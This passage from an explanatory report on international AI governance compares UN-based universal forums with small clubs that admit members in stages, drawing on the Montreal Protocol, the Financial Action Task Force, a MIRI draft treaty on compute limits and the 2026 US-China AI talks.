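Most of the initiatives that Okolo and Raji describe do not compete with other initiatives. At a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed an Africa Declaration on AI, which came with a proposal for a $60 billion investment fund. Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted the Santiago Declaration in 2023 and aligned it with UNESCO's recommendation. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide for governments and companies in 2024.

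Incompatible rules are the more likely problem. ASEAN's guide sorts systems into three risk levels by how much human oversight they need, while the African Union sorts risks by the kind of harm. A company selling the same product in both regions would have to satisfy two schemes, and a regulator in one could not easily rely on an assessment made for the other. Camelli and de Mooij want the UN to help governments recognise one another's assessments without making their laws identical.

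Powerful states also shift to other forums even when a universal one exists. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, give the example of intellectual property. The UN Conference on Trade and Development tried to address the role of intellectual property in trade, but developed states moved the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. The United States has led most of the successful moves like this. Admitting every state removes one motive for building a rival body, but a government that expects to lose the argument still has a motive to leave.

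### When capability spreads

The 90% figure describes frontier development today, but Adan expects many more countries to acquire today's advanced capabilities as development becomes cheaper and knowledge spreads. Some dangerous capabilities may spread soon. Biological design tools, for example, could help someone make a weapon and need comparatively little computing power. One country that fails to stop their publication could endanger all the others.

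The advisory body noted, however, that while the cost of any given AI system falls over time, the cost of the most advanced systems rises, and those are arguably the most important to control. A few countries could therefore remain the only ones with the newest systems, while dozens acquire systems that were the most advanced a few years earlier. An agreement about training the newest models might never need many members, but one about a capability that remains dangerous after it becomes cheap would eventually need nearly every country.

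This argument is about which states must eventually belong, so it does not show that every state must be present at the start. Adan accepts that talks among great powers alone have a place. The case for early universal membership depends on the compliance argument, which is that states that join late will resent or resist the arrangements already in place.

### Avoiding dependence on other countries' rules

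Tony Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, used to negotiate on AI at the UN for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke (2026) writes that many countries see the UN as a way to avoid depending on technology and rules they did not help develop. He explains that they have found unfair international arrangements painful to correct, so they want to take part before new ones become fixed.

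Many countries already depend on foreign technology for AI. Camelli and de Mooij cite an ITU estimate that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs, including every country in Africa and South America. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. A seat at the UN cannot change that soon, but it could give these countries some influence over the terms on which they rent computing capacity.

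Oweke compares AI with debt and tax. Indebted countries are setting up a borrowers' platform at the UN because creditors have largely shaped the system for handling sovereign debt. On tax, developing countries object to how the OECD's "two-pillar" plan divides the right to tax multinational companies, and they have pushed for a UN convention instead. The minimum tax that Adan cites as a small group's success was part of the same plan. More than 130 countries joined the plan, but many of them are now at the UN trying to change the rules, so their signatures were poor evidence that they thought the rules fair.

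The dispute continued in August 2026, when governments met in New York to discuss the first full draft of the convention. OECD members wanted it to recognise existing agreements on sharing tax information. The IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) records Kenya's reply that many UN members had not taken part in making those rules.

The tax talks also show that established rules are slow to correct. Governments have until 2027 to finish, and Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) judged that the August session gave African negotiators a procedural gain but no substantive breakthrough. This slow pace supports Oweke's preference for prevention, which is still possible in AI because there is no comparable body of rules to undo.

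The comparison works less well for frontier development. A developing country can tax some of a foreign company's sales on its territory even if the company's home government objects. It can likewise regulate how people there use a foreign AI model, but it has no similar power over how an American developer trains and tests new models. Universal negotiations are therefore likely to give these countries more influence over the sale and use of AI than over the development of the most advanced models.

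Oweke also argues that at the review of the Global Digital Compact, governments could let the Global Dialogue negotiate a text or begin talks on a legal instrument. Oweke expects that if the UN fails, exclusive clubs will keep making the rules and national policies will grow further apart.

### Whom a vote represents

A universal body is not democratic merely because every government belongs to it, although Camelli and de Mooij contrast "democratic legitimacy" with rules made by clubs. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Many of the governments casting these votes did not win a free election, and some use AI to watch their own citizens.

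Even an elected government may neglect some of its people. In the Global Network Initiative's *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*, a participant from Nepal reports that the UN Dialogue gave limited attention to Indigenous communities, sexual and gender minorities, and people with disabilities.

Supporters of the UN have two replies. One is to admit people other than diplomats. *Pathways to inclusion*, a policy brief on the global majority, presents civil society as a counterbalance to concentrated power because it can voice the concerns of the people AI affects most. Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that, before the Geneva meeting, two coalitions from developing countries issued a joint statement denouncing the emerging AI order as illegitimate and asking the Dialogue to help correct it. Such groups can press governments but have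 no vote, and those in the most repressive countries may be unable to speak at all.

A small group of states represents outsiders even less well than the United Nations does. A farmer in Kenya cannot vote out the American, British or Japanese government. The Kenyan government may represent that farmer imperfectly, but it has more reason than the G7 to care about the effects of AI in Kenya. This argument is weaker where a government is a danger to its own people. For example, an authoritarian state that votes against limits on surveillance does not represent the people under surveillance.

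### Small delegations

An equal vote is less useful to a government that lacks the expertise to judge what it is voting on. Tech Policy Press' *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* warns that governments without their own experts cannot negotiate confidently with frontier developers, and may in effect hand their lawmaking to foreign consultants or companies. Camelli and de Mooij expect small states at the Dialogue to face companies whose technical advantages give them political influence. Participation is also uneven. More than 40 countries took part in the early consultations on the Dialogue, which the United Nations Foundation described as strong engagement, but they make up only about a fifth of the UN's membership.

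Small states can pool their efforts through the Group of 77 and China, where one negotiator can speak for 134 countries, most of which could not follow every meeting themselves. But their common position has to suit both India, which has a large AI industry, and island states with almost none. Okolo and Raji propose university research centres, fellowships for policymakers, regional hubs and money for travel. Some of this has begun. AI Safety Asia trains civil servants, and the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa has done policy research since 2024.

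Money is the main obstacle. The advisory body estimated that building AI capacity would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies. That was less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023, but far more than the UN was spending. At the time, the digital transformation stream of its joint development fund had financed only one project, worth $250,000.

### Blocking the willing

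If every state must agree, one reluctant state can block an agreement. Cihon and colleagues recount that talks on autonomous weapons under a UN arms convention went so slowly that campaigners threatened to move them elsewhere. Campaigners against landmines had done this in the 1990s. The resulting Ottawa Treaty bans landmines, but several major military powers never joined it.

Supporters reply that the UN can decide by vote. The General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel over American objections, and the talks on a UN tax convention show that governments can also draft a treaty by majority vote. In early 2025, France, Italy, Malta, Britain and the Czech Republic tried to require consensus in those talks. CESR's *Unpacking the first organizational session of the UNTC* reports that the proposal lost 98 to 42 and that a simple majority will decide on the convention.

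The minority can still refuse to take part. Agence Europe's *United Nations makes progress on development of universal cooperation convention* reports that the United States left the tax talks as soon as they opened, saying that the talks' aims conflicted with American interests. In August 2026, one of the officials leading the talks reminded delegates that a majority would decide if consensus failed. In response, European delegates asked that countries be allowed to choose which provisions applied to them. The Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention advances toward zero draft* (2026) reports that governments at the OECD had meanwhile agreed on a "side-by-side" arrangement exempting American multinationals.

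A vote therefore lets willing states act but gives them no power over the others. That may be enough for rules on how governments use AI in schools, courts or hospitals, because each willing state controls its own institutions. It is not enough to limit frontier development, because a treaty without the United States would leave out most of the computing power.

### One body or many

Universal membership does not require a single institution. UNESCO and the ITU both admit nearly every state and work on AI. The advisory body counted 29 documents specifically about AI from the UN and related organisations, none of them binding. Cihon and colleagues examined the separate question of centralisation, which they define as the degree to which one institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues.

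They found two clear advantages to a central institution. One is its power to influence other agreements. After governments created the WTO, negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaching its rules. Without such an authority, agreements can work against each other. For example, the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, although they are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly thirty years to resolve the conflict. The other advantage is cost, because a poor country or a small campaign group can follow one institution more easily than a dozen.

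However, central institutions are slow to build. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 countries needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. In this case, including more members took more time, but the agreement was broader and the cut was larger.

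Central institutions can also be brittle. Lobbyists need to influence only one body, although powerful interests can afford to attend many. An institution may struggle to adapt, as the International Labour Organization did in the 1990s, and a useless one can stand in the way of something better. Cihon and colleagues call a badly designed central body "a fate worse than fragmentation". They also doubted that one institution could have both strict rules and wide membership, though differentiated commitments would ease that problem. They thought the design would determine whether centralisation improved coordination or prevented states from shopping for a convenient forum.

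The UN's new bodies have too little power to make these gains and losses large. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) points out that the Global Dialogue is not a regulator. Governments can use the coming review to change or close a body that does not work, which offers some protection against brittleness. They have not yet saved on costs, because the summits continue and the Dialogue is one more meeting for a small ministry to attend. Member states could give the UN more authority at the review, but a body with real power over AI would be a more attractive target for lobbyists and harder to fix if it were badly designed.

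## The case for starting small and widening later

Governments can combine the two routes. A small group could write the rules and admit other states later, or it could handle frontier AI while the UN handles everything else. People who favour these combinations accept that a small group can agree on more, but they do not want most of the world to be left out permanently.

### Admitting states in order of willingness

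In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the formal argument for admitting states in sequence. In their model, states differ in how much cooperation they want. Members vote on a single rule that all must follow, so how much cooperation it requires depends on who belongs to the group at the time of the vote. If every state joins at once, the reluctant ones help choose the rule, and it requires little cooperation.

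Suppose only the keenest states begin. They adopt a deep rule and invite the next keenest state, which must choose between joining on those terms and staying out. Once it joins, the members invite the next one, and so on.

Starting small changes what happens when a reluctant state refuses a deep rule. If the state is a founder, it can hold out for a shallower rule. If it applies later, refusing leaves it outside while the others carry on, so it may accept terms it would have voted against as a founder. Newcomers also arrive a few at a time, so they cannot immediately outvote the states that wrote the rule. If loosening the rule takes more than a simple majority, they may be unable to do it for a long time.

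Downs and his co-authors concluded that admitting states in this order eases the trade-off between breadth and depth. The trade-off remains because each new member is less keen than the ones before it. The founders must eventually loosen the rule, wait for the remaining states to become more willing, or stop admitting members.

In the five-state example about testing AI models, three founding states have agreed on a strictness of 6, for a total of 18, and the fourth state will accept at most 3. If the founders keep the rule at 6, the fourth state stays out for now. It may become more willing later, for instance if the founders make testing cheaper or membership becomes more valuable.

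| What happens | Members | Uniform rule | Total strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five start together | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| The three keenest start | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| They lower the rule to 3 to admit the fourth | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| They wait until the fourth will accept 5 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| They wait until the fourth will accept 6 | 4 | 6 | 24 |

Admitting the fourth state increases the total only if the new rule is stricter than 4.5, since four states at 4.5 add up to 18, the same as three states at 6. At 5 the total rises to 20, but each founder tests less strictly than before. If only the three founders have frontier developers, and safety depends on the least careful of those developers, admitting the fourth state on these terms reduces safety.

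Waiting also leaves the fourth state without agreed tests until it joins. Differentiated commitments would let it join immediately, so admitting states in sequence is most useful where one rule has to apply to everyone, as with a common safety test.

### What makes a club grow

Even a patient group needs some way to make outsiders more willing to join. In *The Club Approach*, Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues (2019) used a computer simulation to study how a small climate club might attract members. The simulation included 141 actors, counting the EU as one, which together produce 98% of the world's emissions. Each club member must spend 1% of its GDP on cutting emissions. If all 141 did so, they would avoid climate damage worth 3% of world output.

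The researchers chose some "enthusiastic" actors to found the club. The other, reluctant actors each join only if they would gain more than the 1% they have to spend, and they decide again whenever the membership changes. At the end, the founders abandon the club if it has left them worse off.

The club has two ways to attract reluctant countries. It can offer easier trade with other members, a club benefit that is worth more as the members' combined economy grows. Members can also make conditional commitments, promising to spend more on cutting emissions if a particular country joins. That country then suffers less climate damage, which may outweigh the cost of joining.

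The table gives the share of global emissions that the final club covered. A club of the United States and the EU would add about 0.3% to each member's GDP with a small benefit and about 0.6% with a medium benefit.

| Founders | Small benefit | Small benefit plus conditional commitments | Medium benefit | Medium benefit plus conditional commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0% | 0% | 0% | 76% |
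| United States | 41% | 47% | 47% | 77% |
| EU | 36% | 50% | 61% | 79% |
| United States and EU | 50% | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| 30 most vulnerable countries | 30% | 44% | 30% | 80% |

Combining conditional commitments with a club benefit worked much better than either method alone. Without a club benefit, conditional commitments helped only two of the ten founding groups tested. With a medium benefit added, all ten grew to cover between 76% and 80% of emissions, in most cases with only 11 to 13 members. A large benefit, worth about 0.75% of GDP to the United States and the EU, brought in every country for eight of the ten groups even without conditional commitments, but the researchers considered a benefit that large very optimistic.

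The club tended to grow in jumps, because each large economy that joined made membership more valuable to the next. For the same reason, the United States or the EU could start a successful club alone with a modest benefit, while China could not. The club also had to admit any country that met its terms. Hovi and colleagues argue that real climate clubs have achieved little because they offer neither exclusive benefits nor conditional commitments.

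These results assume fairly favourable conditions, in which the simulated countries always keep their promises and no factories move to countries outside the club. Adding the effects of recent military disputes to the simulation made deals between the largest emitters harder, mainly because of China's conflicts with the United States and India.

An AI club could offer access to chips and models and promise stricter testing once another country with frontier developers joined. But the simulation assumes that a club covering half of all emissions delivers half of the climate benefit. A club covering half of frontier AI might deliver far less than half of the safety, since a careless developer outside it could still cause a disaster. China also joins many of the simulated clubs because it would suffer large losses from climate change. It is much less certain that its government expects comparable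 losses from advanced AI.

### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty on the ozone layer is probably the best precedent for an agreement that gained members and strengthened its obligations at the same time, but it did not start as an exclusive club. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) convened the negotiations and invited all states to the final conference, according to its *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987). Fifty-five states took part, along with the European Economic Community, while India sent only observers. Membership was small at first because the treaty took effect in January 1989, before most countries had ratified it.

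Those members could use trade restrictions to press other countries to join. Under the original text of UNEP's *Article 4*, they had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export the chemicals to non-members either. The members also agreed to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals and to stop importing those products from non-members. They could exempt a non-member from these restrictions if it proved that it was complying fully with the treaty's rules.

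*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for the negotiations on plastic pollution, identifies two reasons for restricting trade with non-members: to encourage countries to join and to make it harder for outsiders to benefit without sharing the effort. An encyclopedia entry, *Montreal Protocol*, adds that the protocol's trade restrictions prevented companies from moving production to a non-member and exporting back to the members. Governments that regulate AI face a similar risk that companies will relocate.

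Trade restrictions did not bring every country in. When the members met in London in June 1990, the 60 of them accounted for more than 90% of production and consumption of the chemicals, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). But 100 UN member states had still not joined, including China and India, which together had over a third of the world's people and could have become very large producers.

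Several developing countries complained in London about the existing terms. One said it had to turn investors away because of its quota, and that the treaty would hold developing countries to a level 70% below that of developed ones. Others asked for money and for technology at a fair price. The members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. Her offer was conditional, much like the commitments in the climate simulation, but the extra money would go to developing countries rather than to Britain's own efforts.

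China announced that it intended to join the Montreal Protocol, and a day later India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, said she would urge her government to do the same. "Many of our concerns have now been met," she said (Los Angeles Times, 1990). China joined in June 1991. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* counted 71 members, including 13 developing countries that had joined since the London meeting. India deposited its papers to join on 19 June 1992 (United Nations, 1992). By October 2019 the protocol had 198 members, according to the NUS Centre for International Law.

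The rules became stricter as the membership grew. The 1987 text required members to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s. In London, members agreed to phase them out by 2000 and to control other chemicals too, although developing countries had longer to comply. Production and consumption of the main group, the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), fell by more than 80% within a decade, according to Dugoua (2021).

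Frontier AI resembles CFCs in that a few countries produce most of it and its harm crosses borders. Members of an agreement could also withhold something that outsiders need, such as advanced chips. Restrictions on the models themselves would be harder to enforce than restrictions on CFCs, because anyone who has a model's weights can send them abroad over the internet without getting past customs officers, as CFC smugglers had to.

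Under the Montreal Protocol, chemical companies could develop substitutes for CFCs and keep selling to the same customers, but an AI developer that has to delay its most capable model may have nothing equally valuable to sell instead. The Montreal precedent is therefore more encouraging for rules that let developers sell models after testing than for rules that stop them from building the models at all.

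### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force began with only 16 members: the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries. In 1990 they published 40 recommendations against money laundering. China joined in 2007 and India in 2010, and by the end of 2023 the task force had 40 members. Including members of its regional partner bodies, more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, though most had no part in writing the original recommendations.

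The task force relied heavily on pressure to get other countries to cooperate. In June 2000 it published a list of 15 countries and territories that it considered uncooperative, including Russia, Israel, Liechtenstein and the Pacific island of Nauru. It asked its members' banks to take special care over business with them, which made ordinary payments slower and more expensive. It later added eight more. All 23 changed enough of their laws or practices to get off the list, the last of them in October 2006.

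Some listed countries later became members. Russia left the list in 2002 and joined the task force in 2003, and Israel joined in 2018. The other members suspended Russia in 2023 over its invasion of Ukraine.

Passing laws against money laundering is easier than enforcing them. The Financial Action Task Force reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still did poorly at putting them into effect. An AI standards body could have the same trouble if governments required safety tests but had nobody able to check the results.

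Tom Wheeler's comparison between this task force and an AI standards body works best for countries without frontier developers, which may need foreign chips and models as much as Nauru needed foreign banks. But fear of fines gives banks a reason to avoid risky customers, while a chip company loses a sale whenever it turns a customer away and may lobby for weaker restrictions.

### Dividing the work between two tracks

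Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed splitting the summit series into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI, including risks that cross borders. Track 2 would cover how AI could serve the public interest and would include many more countries.

Countries would qualify for Track 1 through criteria such as their AI capabilities, their authority over leading developers, their experts and their regulations. The proposal names 16 potential members:

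- in Europe, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom
- in Asia and the Pacific, Australia, China, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea
- in North America and the Middle East, Canada, the United States and the United Arab Emirates

Leading AI companies would take part as well, as observers if governments decided that only states could be members.

Track 1 would have most of the power. Its members would form a steering committee, set their own agenda and choose future hosts from among themselves two years in advance. Each host would set the agenda for Track 2, and both the host and the steering committee could propose countries to invite. Past, present and future hosts would plan together. A small permanent team would work with staff appointed by the host, which should make earlier promises harder to forget. Track 1 countries would also meet between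 the annual summits to discuss technical progress.

The link to the UN would be loose. The summit organisers would coordinate their dates with UN meetings, share information and leave broader digital policy to the UN. Velasco and colleagues thought regular contact would make both efforts more legitimate, but they did not propose giving the UN a vote on Track 1's decisions.

No African or Latin American country is on the proposed list for Track 1. Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so the new design would have reduced their role in the main talks. Hosting would rotate among regions, but only Track 1 countries could bid, so no African or Latin American country could host unless the list changed. Switzerland, the host for 2027, could not have bid either. The proposal calls for periodic reviews of the criteria, which could let more countries in,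 but a country that needs its own advanced AI industry to qualify may not do so for a very long time.

Unlike the model of Downs and his co-authors, which would admit the most willing states first, the proposal's Track 1 would begin with the most capable. Track 1 would include both the United States and China, but any uniform rule could be no stricter than the more reluctant of the two would accept. A group of the most willing states might agree on a much stricter rule but cover very little.

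The founders of the Montreal Protocol largely avoided this problem because the states willing to join also consumed most of the chemicals. An AI agreement could start the same way only if at least one of the two leading countries were willing to join.

### Finished rules for latecomers

The main objection to starting small is that the founders ask latecomers to accept finished rules, which Adan warned may by then be too hard to change. The Financial Action Task Force gave small states a particularly poor choice between adopting standards written by others and losing business with the world's banks. Nauru complied, but that does not mean its government thought the standards were fair.

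The objection is hard to answer because admitting members in stages works partly by limiting what newcomers can change. If each new member could renegotiate the main rule, the founders would lose much of the depth of cooperation they had gained by starting with a smaller group.

Supporters of starting small can point to the 1990 London meeting, where members of the Montreal Protocol tightened the ban on CFCs and offered money and help with technology to attract China and India. The founders of an AI agreement could similarly insist on a strict safety test while negotiating over who pays for it, how long new members have to comply and what access to models they receive. They could also set dates for reviewing the rules, as the Montreal Protocol did, so that newcomers could raise complaints without the founders' permission.

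But China and India had unusual bargaining power, because their future production could have undone much of what the other members achieved. Kenya cannot make a similar threat about frontier AI. It would have more influence if it negotiated alongside other developing countries, as it does at the UN through the Group of 77 and China, and did so before the founders settled the terms of entry.

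## The case that the United States and China matter more than the forum

Some people think the choice between a small club, the United Nations and a club that grows matters much less than what the United States and China are willing to do. In their view, almost any forum could produce a useful agreement on frontier AI if both governments wanted one, but none could if either refused.

### Why two governments might be enough

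The United States and China have about nine-tenths of the computing power, and each can give the other an assurance that no third country can. A government that slows its own developers wants to know that its main rival has slowed down too, and signatures from states without frontier developers do not reassure it.

A bargain between the United States and China would be easier if both feared advanced AI enough that each would hold back as long as the other did. Each would then mainly need a way to check that the other was complying. If each would rather race ahead while the other holds back, the agreement must also penalize cheating enough to deter it. Other governments could help with inspections or penalties, but they could not make the bargain for the two countries.

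Tanner and colleagues report a similar judgment from a closed discussion in July 2026. Participants doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much of substance that September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues, such as how to respond to incidents involving models with published weights. They also agreed that American engagement would improve the prospects of any multilateral forum.

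### A draft agreement led by two states

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligent AI, perhaps for decades. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the paper in November 2025, with the full text of a possible treaty. The institute, an American organisation, expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods.

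The draft limits the computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors can refuse. Smaller runs need no approval. Because better algorithms could make up for less computation, the draft also restricts some research.

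Any state could join the coalition, but an Executive Council would govern it, and at first the council's only members would be the United States and China. They would provide the budget, approve surprise inspections and appoint the head of a technical body that runs the system day to day. The council could act only if both agreed, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The two countries could add members to the council or invite other states to join a debate without a vote.

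Scher and colleagues want few states to have a say in rule changes because the rules may need to change quickly. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²³ within roughly two years to keep out the same models. Their proposal would therefore let the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

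Adding vetoes would make approval less likely. If each council member had a 90% chance of accepting a given change, independently of the others, two members would both accept it 81% of the time, and ten would all accept it 35% of the time. Real governments influence one another, so the drop might be smaller.

The draft limits how many states can change the rules, but not how many can join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Similarly, if algorithms kept improving threefold a year outside the pact, developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would need about 2.1 years to match today's leading models.

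A pact between the United States and China would therefore give them time to bring in everyone else. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to follow, either for security and access to permitted AI or under pressure from sanctions. They point to the nuclear arms treaties that made the United States and the Soviet Union responsible for verifying each other's compliance. But they acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough about superintelligence to sign such an agreement, and suggest starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures.

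### How a seven-month lead affects the bargain

A limit on computation hurts the leading country more than its rival, because the leader gives up an advantage. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper for a July workshop in Seoul, Finke (2026) says that the size of that lead matters. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and that the United States, the other NATO members and China all sign a limit on computation.

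Finke discusses the effect of the gap only briefly. With a larger lead, a government that cares mainly about safety could insist on lifting the limit only once the danger had fallen, even if this was hard to verify and no earlier treaty had such a condition. It would have less room to insist on terms its rival disliked if its lead were small.

The incentives may also change over time. If the United States has only a short lead, it has less to lose by stopping and less time to spend on safety if it continues alone. China would gain from a limit that held back a rival with more chips, but it would gain less if it expected to catch up anyway. Both might accept a deal more readily when they are close than when either expects to pull far ahead.

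A member may also want to leave the agreement. Finke imagines a country outside it acquiring enough chips to train a model at the limit and starting to build a data centre. Members would want to be free to respond before the data centre was ready. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study require longer notice.

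Finke chose the four-month notice period with an outsider in mind. If the United States or China withdrew, the other would have four months to prepare, which is more than half of the present American lead. But a government that wanted to get ahead could cheat instead of giving notice. Finke expects reputational damage to be the main deterrent to cheating unless members can shut down one another's chips.

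### The United States and the UN

The United States takes part in the UN's work on AI but rejects UN authority over the technology. It promoted a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, but in February 2026 it voted against the Scientific Panel's proposed members. It also did not sign the declaration at the earlier Paris summit, so its objections are not only to the UN.

The United States sent working-level officials rather than ministers to the first Global Dialogue in Geneva that July. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Four months later, Donald Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

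### Two rival groups

The United States has put more effort into Pax Silica, the supply-chain group it launched in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Chile, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026. Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

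The group's first funding has little to do with AI safety. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department plans three awards of $1 million to $50 million for a system to speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports. The system could one day help governments track where chips go, which an agreement like the draft treaty would require, but that is not its stated purpose.

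China's premier, Li Qiang, announced plans for a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. It will be based there, admit any country and help developing countries build and use AI, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). The same statement supports a central role for the UN and endorses both of its new AI bodies, so China does not present its organisation as a replacement for them.

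A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the planned organisation with 14 other AI bodies and agreements. They scored each one's emphasis on five themes from 0 to 1 and combined the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

China's organisation scored +2, the UN's new bodies 0 and the G7's Hiroshima Process −1.5. China's organisation is open to any state, has no test of shared values and centres its agenda on development, a combination that none of the established global bodies in the comparison offered. A government that dislikes conditions about democracy or human rights therefore has a reason to join it.

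The planned organisation also scored 1 out of 5 for formal structure, one of the lowest scores, because its proposers had not yet specified who would pay or how members would make decisions. Guey and colleagues based their scores for the organisation on announcements, which tend to be broader and more generous than negotiated rules.

After the signing, speakers at the July discussion noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and described the organisation as more about optics than clear commitments. One suggestion was that China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

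Pax Silica does not include China, and the World AI Cooperation Organization does not include the United States. Either group could add many members without making an agreement on frontier AI more likely. Several participants in the discussion worried that the two groups together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs.

### Direct talks

The two governments also agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and they met in Geneva the following May. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of the talks as modest.

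More than two years then passed without another official AI dialogue. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, found this remarkable given the pace of AI development. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao argues that the two countries should cooperate in practical ways while they compete.

The talks have picked up since Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, when Xi visited Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. They planned the next exchange for November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

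US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither side had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

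Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start a major military operation on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The UN's two new AI bodies could not have negotiated this, because their mandate excludes military AI.

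The Chinese account is vaguer. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If neither intended to let AI start a major operation anyway, the promise requires little change in what they do.

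The rivalry has continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead. He and Xi both seem to want warnings about accidents, but such warnings would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

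Even a modest agreement needs officials who can carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the United States and China both need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response. Without them, it warns, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

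### Who has the power and the motive

Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, has criticised writing on AI governance for neglecting power. His *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) reviews a book by Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, and counts more than 400 uses of the word "we". Chesterman objects that explaining why "we" need global governance does not explain why the states and companies with the power to create it would do so. These states and companies have different kinds of power and may have little incentive to use it for a common purpose.

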